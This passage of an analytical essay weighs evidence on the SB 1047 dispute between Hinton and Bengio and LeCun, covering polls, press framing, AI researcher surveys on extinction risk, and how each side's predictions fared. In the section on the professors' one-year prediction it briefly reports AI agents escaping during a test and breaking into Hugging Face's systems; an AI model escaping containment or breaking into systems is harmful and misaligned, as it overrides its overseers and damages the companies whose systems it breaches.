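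This result provides no evidence that Hinton and Bengio won voters over. It also doesn't prove that their names put people off, because the question gave new arguments for each side and some respondents may have been reacting to Musk or Pelosi. A better test would randomly assign people to answer the same question with or without a sentence about Hinton. Detecting a five-point effect reliably would take about 1,500 people in each group.

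Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on the three laureates and an AI bill. The nearest one concerned AI's effects on the environment. Negative messages increased support for regulation, but it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. In another experiment, with 1,200 Americans, emotional appeals about extinction raised support for regulation, and hopeful appeals raised it most. That experiment tested the effect of tone and did not compare messengers. A Nobel laureate might be more persuasive than an anonymous scientist, but these results suggest that campaigners should pay at least as much attention to the message as to the messenger.

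Other evidence on expert warnings is weaker. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) calls the 2023 extinction statement the most successful attempt to get public and media attention, but finds little strong evidence that prominent warnings increased public interest in regulation. People may still listen to scientists. University AI researchers were among the most trusted sources on AI safety in a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict rules, though one in five respondents trusted nobody.

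By September 2026, most Americans saw some risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The poll followed both new warnings from industry figures and a summer in which AI agents had broken into real companies' systems, so the result can't be attributed to the warnings alone.

### The quarrel in the press

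Reporters found the laureates a convenient way to present the dispute. In August 2024 the Columbia Journalism Review named Hinton as a supporter of SB 1047 and LeCun and Li as critics, and quoted LeCun's view that the bill rested on a "completely hypothetical science fiction scenario". The headline on Goldman's article used Wiener's comparison with the Jets and the Sharks, the rival gangs in *West Side Story*. By 2026 journalists were applying similar labels to other researchers. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) featured Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon.

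These articles show how reporters used famous names, but no study appears to have measured whether the names attracted more coverage, or what effect calling the scientists "godfathers" had. The framing leaves out people who fit neither Hinton's camp nor LeCun's, such as Gabriel Weil, a law professor whom CJR also mentioned. He thought SB 1047 was too weak and wanted developers to be liable even for harms they could not foresee.

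In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) make the broader criticism that a few technology leaders and prominent scientists dominate the debate while the public hears little from working researchers. They surveyed thousands of researchers but did not analyse news coverage.

### What AI researchers think

The surveys don't support LeCun's claim that an overwhelming majority of AI researchers agree with him. They also don't show the expert consensus that backers of SB 1047 implied by calling Hinton and Bengio the field's most cited scientists.

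For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed people who had published at leading AI venues. In October 2023, 2,778 of them responded, 15% of those contacted. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that machines better than people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more. But 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. As LeCun would predict, most respondents did not expect a catastrophe, but many gave it a substantial chance.

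Critics objected to the survey's focus on extinction. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Open Philanthropy, which also funded the Center for AI Safety, helped pay for the survey. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that people underestimate the survey's methods because of misunderstandings. Grace and colleagues paid respondents $50 and told them in the invitation only that the subject was the future of AI progress, which should have limited the number who joined because of strong views on extinction. Only about 10% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than people. The exact percentages still deserve little trust, because small changes in wording greatly changed the answers to some questions.

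The UCL team asked researchers in June and July 2024 what "one thing" most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, and the largest group, 11%, named malicious use. This is limited evidence against Hinton, because someone can fear fake news most and still put the chance of extinction at 10%. Another 4% named alignment or control, the problem behind many fears of extinction, and Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* also acknowledges this larger group. The team's reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the 4,260 answers it analysed came from 4.3% of those invited.

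In the same survey, O'Donovan and colleagues found that most researchers agreed with LeCun that advanced models should be open source, though the survey did not define "open source". Two-thirds thought that the creators of AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects, which is much closer to Hinton and Bengio's position than to the view that responsibility lies with users. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), 40% opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% favoured it.

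Smaller surveys are also mixed. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, which supports LeCun's technical view. Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The respondents fell into two camps, one regarding AI as a controllable tool, which is close to LeCun's view, and the other regarding it as an uncontrollable agent, which is close to Hinton's.

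Small survey samples may be unrepresentative. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) surveyed only 120 experts, though researchers emailed 8,000 and offered each a $50 gift card for ten minutes' work.

Researchers may since have moved towards Hinton and Bengio. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 35% of researchers said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions and samples differ, so the size of the shift is uncertain. None of these surveys asked about SB 1047, and a researcher who wants slower progress may still dislike a particular bill.

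### The professors' one-year prediction

In their August 2024 letter, Hinton, Bengio, Lawrence Lessig and Stuart Russell predicted that rejecting SB 1047's basic measures would look even more mistaken within a year, once more capable models came out. They were right that models would become more capable. In early 2024, models tested by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) completed just over 10% of apprentice-level hacking tasks. By the time of UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed half. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete tasks that usually require a human expert with more than ten years' experience. The length of the hacking tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months, which implies a 2.8-fold increase in the year after the letter.

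It is harder to judge whether the veto looked more mistaken. By August 2025 there was no known AI catastrophe that the bill might have prevented, and the annual audits it required would not yet have started. Events in 2026 gave the professors more support. OpenAI asked California to strengthen its law, and Newsom ordered officials to draft a version of the shutdown switch he had vetoed. But SB 1047 might not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face that prompted these changes, because the agents escaped during a test and the bill allowed developers to test dangerous models. The professors were right that the case for regulation would grow, but it took more than a year, and nobody can show that their preferred bill would have worked.

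### LeCun's prediction of slow progress

LeCun wrote in September 2024 that many of the bill's supporters had a distorted view of what AI would soon be able to do. He was wrong about hacking, one of the bill's main concerns. By June 2026, he was making an exception for mathematics and coding when he said language models weren't very smart.

Many of his colleagues also underestimated progress. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 expected AI to write a best-selling novel about 20 years before it could solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, with the company's Claude model, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge guided the early work, and the survey's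 milestone required a solution without further human input, but the forecast was still far too late.

LeCun was right about part of his claim, that AI company employees wildly overestimated their employers' lead. Competitors soon caught up. In early 2025 OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek announced comparable models, one closed and one open-weight, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*. Closed models pulled ahead again within months, but the best open ones stayed only months behind. LeCun's broader argument, that language models alone won't reach human-level intelligence, doesn't depend on how well they write code.

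### Whether regulation killed open models

LeCun predicted in July 2024 that SB 1047 would "essentially kill open source AI". The bill never took effect, so his prediction can be tested only against weaker laws. Open releases continued under those laws. Mistral, which accepted the European code of practice, released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4, The Next Web reported in October 2026. Amazon, which does business in California, released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*. That was 11 months after the state's SB 53 took effect.

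This is good evidence against the idea that any regulation of models ends open release, but weak evidence about SB 1047, because LeCun's side feared liability above all and SB 53 added none. Senator Wiener's office described SB 53 as writing the companies' existing voluntary commitments into law, so it required little that the largest developers had not already promised. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) compared developers and governments in several countries and found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly.

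Meta's retreat from open weights is also weak evidence for the prediction. When Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026, it had already refused to sign the European code, and no California law made it liable for what others did with its models. Meta could have made the same decision without any new law, for commercial reasons or because of its own view of the risks.
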